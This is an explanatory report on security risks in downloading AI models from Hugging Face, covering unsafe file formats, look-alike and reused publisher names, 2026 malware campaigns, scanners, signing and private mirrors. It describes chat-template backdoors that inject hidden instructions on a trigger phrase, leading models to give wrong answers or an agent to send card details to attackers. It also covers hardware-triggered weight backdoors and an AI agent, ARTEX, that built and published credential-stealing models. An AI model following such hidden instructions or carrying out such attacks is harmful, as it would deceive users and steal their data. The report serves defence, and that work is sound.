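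CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes another problem in Transformers, which became public in September. One loading function saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent to run it. If the user refused, the file stayed in a folder that later loads might use. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, knew of no patch as of 1 September.

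Updates help only with flaws that someone has found and fixed. Pluto Security therefore recommends loading models in an isolated environment that holds no passwords or keys and cannot connect to outside servers. Malicious code may still run there, but there is little to steal and no easy way to send anything out. Pellow could test its model in such an environment before moving it to the server. That would limit the damage from a pickle, a custom Python file or a loader flaw, but Pellow would still copy any instructions hidden in the chat template to the server with the model.

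### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, usually written in the Jinja2 language, that joins the system prompt and the conversation into the exact text a model receives. It also marks who is speaking. The runtime, the software that runs the model, applies the template before every reply. GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the template and the weights together. Other formats usually keep the template in a separate file.

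A template can run an attacker's code on the machine if the runtime gives it unrestricted use of Python. A flaw of this kind affected `llama-cpp-python`, a library for running GGUF models, until 2024, when its developers restricted what templates could do. A restricted template can still add text to the conversation, because that is part of its normal function.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned this into a backdoor. They added fewer than ten lines to the template in a GGUF file and left the weights alone. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, the altered template makes

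- π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase τ
- T(m), if it does not

Here π is a hidden instruction that the model receives before the operator's system prompt. Without the trigger, both templates produce identical text. The attacker gains control of the model's input when the user types the trigger, and can choose as the trigger a phrase that the intended victims are likely to use anyway.

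The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" activated an instruction in the altered template to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. Alone, either the phrase or the altered template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In another test, the template contained an instruction to include an attacker's web address in answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible and 67% when it was encoded.

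Fogel and colleagues repeated these tests with three of the models on four runtimes, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This makes sense because every runtime executes the same template and passes the same text to the model.

The attack is more serious when the model can take actions. The researchers ran a web-browsing agent on an altered model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The payment form triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials with tasks that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

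On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower rate does not mean it detected the attack. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the attack bypasses every defence they tested. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36% on another set of tasks, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

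*BadTemplate* (2026) tests the same idea on six open models and three closed ones. Outsiders cannot replace a closed model's template, so for those models the researchers put the hidden instruction in the system prompt. This tests whether a closed model would obey such an instruction, not whether an attacker could plant one.

GGUF files are a good target because the original developer often didn't make them. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers produce quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Fogel and colleagues found that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but that these had only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough that people could plausibly review them all. Pellow can compare the template in its file with the one the model's developer published. A difference justifies a closer look but doesn't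 prove an attack, since companies often customise templates.

Attackers are already using altered templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the five malicious models that malspark's November scan found on Hugging Face. All five were GGUF files, and they came from two campaigns. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so there may be fewer victims than the title suggests.

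The campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k also exploited the layout of GGUF files. The start of a GGUF file lists the position of every tensor, and runtimes ignore anything after the last one. In two models, the attacker used that space to hide a Windows program that gives an outsider remote control of the computer. Loading the model did not start the program. On 26 November, the attacker rewrote both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command to extract and start the program. The attacker would gain control of a computer only if its user copied and ran that command. Before that day, someone who checked only the template would have missed the program already in the file.

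The other campaign, timdedid, targeted agents that can run commands. A trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent that followed the instruction would give the attacker control with no further action by the user. Pellow's assistant cannot run commands, so a similar template could misuse only the assistant's existing tools, such as small refunds and order look-ups.

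### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors is a format for storing tensors and short descriptions of them, such as their names and sizes. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a safetensors file cannot run code the way a pickle can. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors do not fill it exactly. This prevents an attacker from hiding a program after the last tensor, which Mir2k did with GGUF.

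| Format | What a file can carry | What the loader checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, with instructions to call functions | Nothing by default in plain Python; PyTorch's weights-only mode accepts only tensors and simple values | Code runs during loading |
| Safetensors | Tensors and short descriptions | Whether the declared tensors fill the file exactly | Backdoored weights; malicious files elsewhere in the folder |
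| Keras (`.keras`) | Weights, a JSON description of the network and sometimes Python code | Safe mode blocks stored code; recent versions also restrict which functions a file can name | Code runs if the user turns safe mode off or the checks miss a dangerous function |
| GGUF | Weights, token settings and a chat template | Runtimes read the listed tensors and ignore what follows | Hidden instructions in the template; a hidden program after the last tensor |

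In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues described adoption of safer formats such as safetensors as low but gave no percentage. In April, Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face.

If Pellow chose safetensors, it would still have to check everything else in the folder. The Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found started with a configuration file, so using safetensors would not have prevented it. A separate template file can contain the same hidden instructions as a GGUF template. An attacker can also hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, although another program would have to extract and run it.

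Finally, a valid set of numbers can contain a backdoor. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK built one that depends on small differences in how hardware handles decimal numbers. It makes an agent use its tools in ways the attacker chose, but only on particular hardware. A model like this could pass Pellow's tests on an office computer and then misbehave on its rented server.

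## How do attackers get a malicious model chosen on a marketplace?

An attacker has to get people to choose a malicious model from the more than three million on Hugging Face. When Pellow's staff searched for a model, they saw a long list of names with download counts and likes. They couldn't test them all, so they picked a popular one from a publisher they had heard of. An attacker can fake most of these signals or take over a name that people already trust.

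### What people go by

Every model name on Hugging Face gives the publisher, then a slash, then the model. Anyone can open an account under any unused name. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found that very few had the mark. Users therefore couldn't tell whether an unverified organisation was an impostor or had just never applied.

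Download counts measure requests rather than people, so a script can inflate them by fetching the same file thousands of times. An honest company's servers may also raise the count by fetching the file again whenever they restart. Likes come from accounts, which an attacker can create in bulk. The trending list favours recent activity, so a burst of fake interest can push a new repository to the top, where real users find it.

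A model card is the page on which a publisher describes a model, its uses and its limits. Having a card doesn't prove much about a model, because anyone can copy one in seconds. A missing card doesn't prove much either, because the 2023 study found that the ninth most downloaded model on the site, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had none.

Attackers also exploit the marketplace's own reputation. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (December 2026) reported that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, the small applications that the site hosts alongside models, to advertise fake computer game cheats. The people who fell for these pages were looking for cheats rather than models, and at least one of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows computers.

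### Look-alike names

Typosquatting means registering a name close to a popular one and waiting for people to mistype or misread it. For ordinary software libraries, automated checks look for names that differ from a famous one by a letter or two, which is a warning sign.

Those checks work less well on models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small name changes are normal in model naming. A model's name often gives its family, size and format, and someone who publishes a modified copy usually keeps the original name and adds a word. The researchers concluded that existing detectors would catch some look-alikes but miss those that follow this convention.

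One of the malicious models that malspark found in November (see the previous section) was called `Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`. A regular user would take this name to mean a 9-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.5 family, altered so that it no longer refuses requests, in GGUF format. Thousands of legitimate repositories have similar names. ThreatRoundup reports 1,488 downloads for the malicious model, more than half the total for all five malicious models.

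A search for suspiciously similar names therefore can't count attacks, because many of the repositories it finds will be legitimate copies. Someone has to inspect the files to find out which ones are malicious.

### Abandoned publisher names

An attacker may not need a look-alike if the real name is free. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described an attack that it calls Model Namespace Reuse. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, Unit 42 found, the name goes back into the pool and anyone can register it. Suppose a university laboratory called Northbank has published a model that sorts photographs of bicycle parts:

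1. Companies write the name `Northbank/parts-sorter` into their software, and a cloud provider lists the model in its catalogue.
2. The laboratory closes and deletes its account. Requests for the model now fail.
3. An attacker registers the name Northbank and uploads a malicious model called `parts-sorter`.
4. The next time one of those programs asks for `Northbank/parts-sorter`, Hugging Face sends the attacker's files.

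The companies have not changed anything, and their staff may never have known that the laboratory closed. The failed requests in step 2 might have alerted someone.

A transferred model can give even less warning. If Northbank moves its model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. SC Media explains that the redirect stops if the old account is deleted and someone else registers its name and uploads a model under the old title. Users see no interruption because the original works until the attacker's version replaces it.

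Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues both included models from publishers that had disappeared from Hugging Face. SecurityWeek notes that Vertex AI's catalogue, Model Garden, can deploy models directly from Hugging Face. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell, which connects the machine to an outsider and lets them run commands on it. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, this gave them access to the underlying cloud infrastructure on both platforms. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that were vulnerable because they fetch models by name.

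These were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on customers. They are still a serious warning because customers may assume that a large cloud company has checked everything in its catalogue. The operator could guard against the attack by regularly checking that the account behind each listing is still the original one.

### Hijacked accounts

An attacker who steals a publisher's password or access token can upload files under that publisher's name. The download history, likes and any verified mark are genuine, so they will reassure even a user who checks them carefully.

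Tokens are a tempting target because developers put them in scripts and configuration files, where they are easy to publish by accident. A token with write access lets anyone who finds it change the repositories it covers. The 2023 study of model reuse also criticised Hugging Face's organisation accounts for violating least privilege. If members can change repositories they don't work on, one stolen account puts all those repositories at risk.

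In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hexnode reports that about 700 agents took part and divided up work such as searching for credentials. Hugging Face saw no tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), so this was not a case of a hijacked publisher spreading malware. In the three campaigns that follow, the attackers used accounts they had opened themselves.

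### Three campaigns in 2026

#### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a model card copied almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script failed silently on most systems, but on Windows it fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

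The repository topped the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it fit one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

Some of the same accounts followed a publisher called anthfu. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repositories with names such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`. They contained a nearly identical script that took its commands from the same web address. The attacker had probably been active on the site for about two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed.

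#### The fake Qwen2 models

In October, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The Russian-language news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a popular open-weight model, to attract people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If a user turned on the remote code flag, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

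Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model.

Pluto Security warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet is better evidence of harm. It had received about $5,000, so at least some machines had done the mining. The researchers also watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

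#### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November, an account uploaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's small models. Its files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys from servers. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced the malware to ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks. According to Check Point research described in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026), criminals were already using ARTEX to steal credentials and signing certificates.

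JFrog could identify the agent because the agent mistakenly exposed its own API key and database password. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the program on its own machine, and the program sent these credentials to a repository on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, `mistral-7b-utterance`. By then the account had been renamed from `hfusr5488184` to `akashdutta1030`, which looks more like a person's name. JFrog has not identified whoever was directing the agent.

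The table compares the reach of the three campaigns.

| Campaign | Downloads | Time online | Takedown | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter (HiddenLayer) | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Under 18 hours to reach first place | Removed by 8 May, the day after discovery | None reported |
| Fake Qwen2 models (Antipov, on Pluto Security's findings) | More than 32,000 across 31 repositories | Two waves, starting in September | Main model blocked; one copy still available on 31 October | No total; nine machines seen mining |
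| AI agent's models (ThreatRoundup, on JFrog's findings) | No figure reported | Less than a day | All 13 repositories disabled the same day | None known |

The download counts are a poor guide to the damage. The fake Privacy Filter had more than seven times as many downloads as all the Qwen2 fakes combined, yet only the Qwen2 campaign has left public evidence of machines doing the attacker's work. The Privacy Filter attack may still have succeeded, since people whose passwords are stolen may never learn how it happened.

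Several of these repositories contained no model. Neither did an earlier Qwen2 fake that halaali198 (2026) found in March and described in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and its only supposed weights were a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Even a small language model with 500 million parameters takes up about a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, so Pellow's staff could spot such a fake from the file sizes before downloading anything. The check is less useful for tiny test models, which may be one reason the October attacker imitated them.

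### Controls on identity

#### Verified publishers

A verified mark helps when a user knows which organisation should have published a model. Someone looking for Privacy Filter could have avoided the copy by following the link from OpenAI's verified page. The mark helps less with the quantised versions that most people run on their own computers, because volunteers make many of them. It also doesn't protect against a hijacked account.

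#### Reserved names

A marketplace can refuse to register names that resemble those of well-known companies. Such a rule might not have stopped `Open-OSS`, which suggests OpenAI without containing its name. A rule that also protected model names would block the many honest publishers who reuse those names for modified copies.

Retiring the names of deleted accounts is simpler and would prevent the attack Unit 42 demonstrated. The marketplace would lose some good names, and a publisher who deleted an account by mistake would need a way to prove ownership and get the account back.

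#### Pinning an exact version

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which records every change as a commit. Each commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history. If Pellow's software requests a particular commit, it gets the same files every time, whatever the publisher uploads later. Requesting the `main` branch doesn't pin the version, because `main` always points to the newest one.

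Pinning also protects against an attacker who reuses a publisher's name. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the request fails instead of returning the attacker's files. A failed download could still take Pellow's assistant offline. OODA Loop relays advice to also keep a copy of the model in trusted storage, so the software doesn't depend on Hugging Face each time it starts.

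Pinning a commit protects a user from later changes, but not from anything malicious that a review of that commit missed. A user who pinned one of the Mir2k models before the attacker rewrote its chat template would have avoided the new template but still received the Windows program already hidden in the file.

Pinning also doesn't protect against code that a repository fetches from elsewhere. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public web page, and HiddenLayer points out that the attacker could change those commands without changing the repository. A reviewer has to check what such a script connects to as well as what it does on the machine.

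#### Company allow-lists

With an allow-list, a company's staff and servers can load only approved models. The models are chosen by someone with time to check the publisher and the files, rather than by a hurried employee looking at a trending list. Pellow needs only a few models, so it could easily maintain such a list. A research group that tries dozens a week would find it a burden, and its members might try to bypass it.

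Each entry should give the commit as well as the publisher and model. If Pellow's list contained only the name `Northbank/parts-sorter`, the attacker's replacement would also count as approved.

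## How far do scanning, signing and provenance records protect users of a marketplace?

Whoever decides which models go on Pellow's allow-list needs more to go on than a familiar publisher. A scanner can search a model's files for dangerous behaviour, and a signature can confirm who published them. Provenance records are checkable accounts of who made a model, from what and by which process. Researchers have measured scanners far more than signatures or provenance records.

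### Scanners with lists of forbidden functions

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the result beside each one. Its pickle scanner, PickleScan, reads a file's instructions without running them and identifies every function the file would import. It compares these with a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands, and a list of permitted ones. If a function is on neither list, the user has to judge whether it is dangerous. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a forbidden list.

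In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face had not flagged as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Both models contained code that gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. The attacker had packed them with a compression method that PyTorch doesn't use by default, which is probably why PickleScan missed them.

The pickle data inside was also broken partway through, which exposed another weakness in PickleScan. It checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs the instructions in order until one fails. When ReversingLabs made its own broken file with a harmless payload, the payload ran before Python reached the error, but PickleScan reported the error and no dangerous function.

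Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. The damage was probably small. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the archives, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a trial of the technique.

That fix closed one gap between what a scanner reads and what a loader runs. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched for such gaps systematically and tested them on four scanners, including the two that Hugging Face used on its site. They found 22 routes through which five popular frameworks can open pickle data, many involving nested archives. All four scanners missed 19 of the routes. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on all four.

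In their last test, Liu and colleagues looked for ways around the list of forbidden functions. Ordinary library functions often call dangerous ones internally, so an attacker can use a harmless-looking function to do forbidden work. They found 133 functions that an attacker could use this way in Python and three common libraries. The best scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. A language model did much of this work, writing 108 exploits that passed an automatic test, and the researchers confirmed 104 of them by hand. Maintainers who add functions to a list one at a time will struggle to keep up with such a search.

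These rates are for scanner versions from 2025, and Protect AI has since updated its online scanner to cover some of the findings. NVIDIA fixed one risky loading route in its NeMo toolkit but left another open because closing it would have made the software unusable. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and the site's scanners did not detect it.

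### Three newer defences

An alternative is to list what a file may do and refuse everything else. PyTorch's weights-only mode works this way, but its short list suits only simple models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this mode could not load. Some libraries turn the mode off so that their own models will load.

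PickleBall creates a separate list of permitted functions for each library. The user specifies which library made the model, and PickleBall analyzes that library's source code to work out which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When the user opens the model, a modified loader permits only those functions. Creating the list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2%.

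Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked every malicious model but also refused 51 of the harmless ones (20.2%). Most of the refusals came from a single image-recognition library for detecting objects, where only 15 of 51 YOLO models loaded. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models. Five used functions not on its list of unsafe functions, and three fetched more code while loading. An attacker might still get past PickleBall by combining permitted functions to do harm, although nobody had seen such an attack on a model.

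A scanner can also run a model and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, June 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a tool that monitors a model's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Harmless models make much the same requests as one another in each phase, loading and answering, so the researchers could write a list of 4 to 21 expected actions for each framework and phase. RE-MOAT reports anything else. It would report a model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local file, however the model's author hid the code.

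RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in one test, including some that exploited an undisclosed flaw. The team then ran it on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face as they loaded. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody checked the other 77,951 by hand, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. The researchers had also left out about 11,000 files that needed extra software to run.

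RE-MOAT made no mistakes on 334 models from the PickleBall collection, judged by its authors' definition of malicious. They relabelled 21 models as harmless, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar. By the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 26.2% of the malicious models. The relabelling is reasonable if the aim is to catch damage to the computer, but a company might still want to know that a stranger's model runs unexplained code. The team also excluded three models whose attacks work only on Windows, because the tests ran on Linux. Other malware could check whether it is being watched and do nothing until later, and RE-MOAT has no defence against that.

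Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to judge the purpose of a function call as well as its name, because attacks and harmless models can call the same function. For instance, `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, appears in many attacks but also in harmless YOLO models, which use it to find part of their own network. Their tool, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions but replaces each risky step with a placeholder, so that nothing dangerous runs. It then passes the steps connected to a risky function to a language model, which decides whether they look like normal rebuilding of an object or an attack.

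The researchers tested DITTO on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. It caught all 92 and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%). It took 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 for older scanners. The result depends on which language model makes the decision. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also plant text in the file to make the language model classify it as safe. DITTO resisted the one attempt that the researchers describe, but that is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

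| Tool | What it does | Test set (malicious / harmless) | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 84 / 252 (Kellas and colleagues) | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | Uses forbidden and permitted lists | 92 / 959 (Qin and colleagues) | 0% of those it could scan | 28.7% of those it could scan |
| PickleBall | Permits only what the model's library needs | 84 / 252 (Kellas and colleagues) | 0% | 20.2% |
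| RE-MOAT | Watches the model run | 59 / 275, its authors' labels; 80 / 254, earlier labels (Digregorio and colleagues) | 0%; 26.2% | 0%; 0% |
| DITTO | Judges how the file uses risky functions | 92 / 959 (Qin and colleagues) | 0% | 0.7% |

These tests are not fully independent. Qin and colleagues built their test set partly from the PickleBall collection, which Digregorio and colleagues also used, so every row relies on largely the same malicious files. Files designed to defeat the newer tools will probably evade them more often than files made before those tools existed.

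The tools also search for code that attacks the computer. None of them would detect a hidden instruction in a chat template or a backdoor in the weights.

### False alarms across a whole marketplace

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still bury the real attacks. Malspark's November scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, five of them malicious. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

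- harmless repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- false alarms: 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226
- share of alerts that are real: 5 ÷ (5 + 226) ≈ 2.2%

A reviewer would see about 45 false alarms for every malicious model. The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. Two rows use the measured rates for DITTO and PickleScan, which read pickle files rather than GGUF, so those rows only illustrate the scale of the problem.

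| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (assumed) | 23 | 18% |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.7% (DITTO on pickle files) | 1,584 | 0.3% |
| 28.7% (PickleScan on pickle files) | about 65,000 | less than 0.01% |

If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the 231 alerts in the worked example would take 77 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. Hugging Face could spare that much staff time. At DITTO's rate, the same job would take one person about three months, and new models would keep arriving in the meantime.

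A marketplace that automatically deleted everything its scanner flagged would remove about 45 harmless models for each malicious one. Leaving the decision to users also works badly. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had put a "caution" label on about a third of the 8,859 pickle files they examined in popular recent repositories. Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who keep seeing warnings about harmless files stop reading them. Even those who read the warnings may not know whether an unfamiliar function belongs in the model.

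It makes more sense to run each flagged file through a second test before a person reviews it. If that test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about two of the 226 false alarms would remain. In practice, an unusual but harmless model may trigger both tests. Pairing a tool that reads the file with one that runs it should reduce these shared errors. Reviewers also work faster when an alert shows the suspicious steps, as DITTO's reports do, than when it gives only a function name.

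Pellow's position is easier because it uses only a few models and can investigate every alert. Most alerts will still be false, but in the worked example a flagged model is roughly a thousand times more likely to be malicious than one picked at random, which justifies spending an hour investigating it.

### Signatures

Scanning a file doesn't show Pellow who made it, so Pellow also needs a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers a list of all the files in a model, with a hash for each. The list can include the weights, configuration, settings for splitting text into tokens, and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't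 have to change the model to sign it.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account such as a company email address. IBM signs some of its Granite models this way, and IBM tells users how to check them. If Pellow wanted one of these models, the check would go as follows:

1. Pellow downloads the model and its signature file.
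2. Pellow tells the checking program which identity should have signed the model (here, an IBM address) and which service vouches for that identity.
3. The program computes a hash of every file and compares it with the signed list.
4. The program checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the identity Pellow named.

The check fails if anyone has changed, added or removed a file since IBM signed the model, even through IBM's own Hugging Face account. It covers the chat template as well as the weights. Hashing a very large model takes time, so *Sentry* (2025) concentrates on this step.

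Pellow has to get the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's page. The instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also require the user to supply the claimed identity. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account and put that account's name on the model card. The signature would have been valid, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who copied the name from the card.

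Pellow must also refuse unsigned files from a publisher that normally signs. Otherwise, an attacker can just delete the signature.

Few publishers seem to sign their models so far. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites NVIDIA's statement that it signs every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard. None of these sources gives the number of signed models on Hugging Face, where most people download their models.

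A publisher's signature also does not cover the files that many people run. When a volunteer quantises a signed model, the hashes change and the publisher's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new version, but that only shows who made it.

A valid signature doesn't show how a model behaves. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher will sign the backdoored weights in good faith. A dishonest publisher can sign malware, and an intruder who takes over the publisher's signing account can produce valid signatures. Pellow therefore still needs to scan and test a signed model, although a valid signature lets it use what it already knows about the publisher.

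### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For a model, it can name the base model, training datasets, software and licences, and include hashes of the files. CycloneDX, a standard format for these lists, began with software and now also covers models and datasets.

Security teams use a bill of materials mostly after something has gone wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete bills of materials can search them for every model trained on it. Purchasing and legal staff use the same records to check licences. Software can do most of the searching, but only if publishers fill in the entries.

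Publishers mostly leave provenance records blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. These gaps limit what anyone can trace from the site's own records. The percentages also count only whether an entry exists, and a publisher can enter false information by mistake or on purpose.

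A build attestation is harder to fake than a list filled in by hand, and it could help with quantised models. A conversion service could sign a statement that it ran a particular version of a conversion program on a file with one hash and produced a file with another hash. Pellow could then connect the quantised file to the original publisher's signature. Someone else could also repeat the conversion and compare the results.

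A provenance record would show that a quantised model came from the right original, but not that the original was safe. People rarely read an attestation line by line. Usually a program checks it before the model goes live and rejects any model from an unapproved build system, so somebody has to choose the approved systems and keep the list up to date.

### Private mirrors

A company can combine all these checks at one point by running a private mirror, an internal store of approved models. Staff and servers download from the mirror and cannot reach Hugging Face directly. At Pellow, a new model might go through these steps:

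1. An employee requests a particular commit of a model.
2. A separate machine downloads it into quarantine, where no working system can load it.
3. Scanners read the files, and a program checks any signature and build records.
4. The machine loads the model in isolation, without passwords or outside connections, and runs Pellow's tests.
5. A person reviews any alerts and approves or rejects the model.
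6. The mirror stores the approved files with their hashes and the name of the reviewer.

Quarantine also gives other people time to find problems. If Pellow had held every new model for a week, it would have avoided the two fake models that an AI agent published in November, because Hugging Face disabled them the same day. A week would not have been enough for the fake DeepSeek model from anthfu, which had been online for about two weeks when HiddenLayer noticed the campaign. Waiting delays improvements, so Pellow would need a faster route for urgent fixes.

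When Hugging Face deletes a malicious repository, the copy on Pellow's mirror remains. Pellow therefore has to rescan its stored models when scanners improve, and someone has to watch for takedowns. The mirror also gives little protection if developers can bypass it by pasting a Hugging Face address into their code.

### What developers check in practice

Public code suggests that few developers check models when they load them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in outside code, across 5,040 repositories. Another search found 657 of the flagged models in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces.

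The researchers then looked at how developers used the models. They ran a program that finds recurring patterns in code on 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, leaving out test files. Some files passed a model's name straight to a loading function, while others passed it through variables or the developer's own functions first. Some checked a practical condition before loading the model, such as whether a copy was already on disk. No pattern included a hash check, a signature check or any other test of where the model came from.

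The method finds common patterns, so it could miss a careful project that does something unusual. A company might also check its models on a private mirror, and the code that loads them wouldn't show this. A name in a file doesn't prove that anyone ran that code.

The database flags models as unsafe if they could run code in a dangerous way, and many legitimate models fit that description. The flagged model with the most references in the study was one that Hugging Face made for its own software tests. The most often fine-tuned was `Ultralytics/YOLO11`, with 100 direct descendants. Qin and colleagues examined a model from that repository and judged it harmless because it used the suspicious function for normal rebuilding. They also inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour in any. The 22.1% figure therefore doesn't show that developers are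 using thousands of malicious models.

The figure is better evidence that warnings change little. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at code that loads 289 of the flagged models and found 553 places that loaded them without protection against the danger in the warning. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard to turn on. In another 261, the developer had left out an available safeguard or switched it off. Some of these 261 may be safer than they look, because PyTorch has used its weights-only mode by default since version 2.6. But if a project loads pickle files without restrictions, an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can turn a harmless flagged model into a malicious one, and the project will run it.

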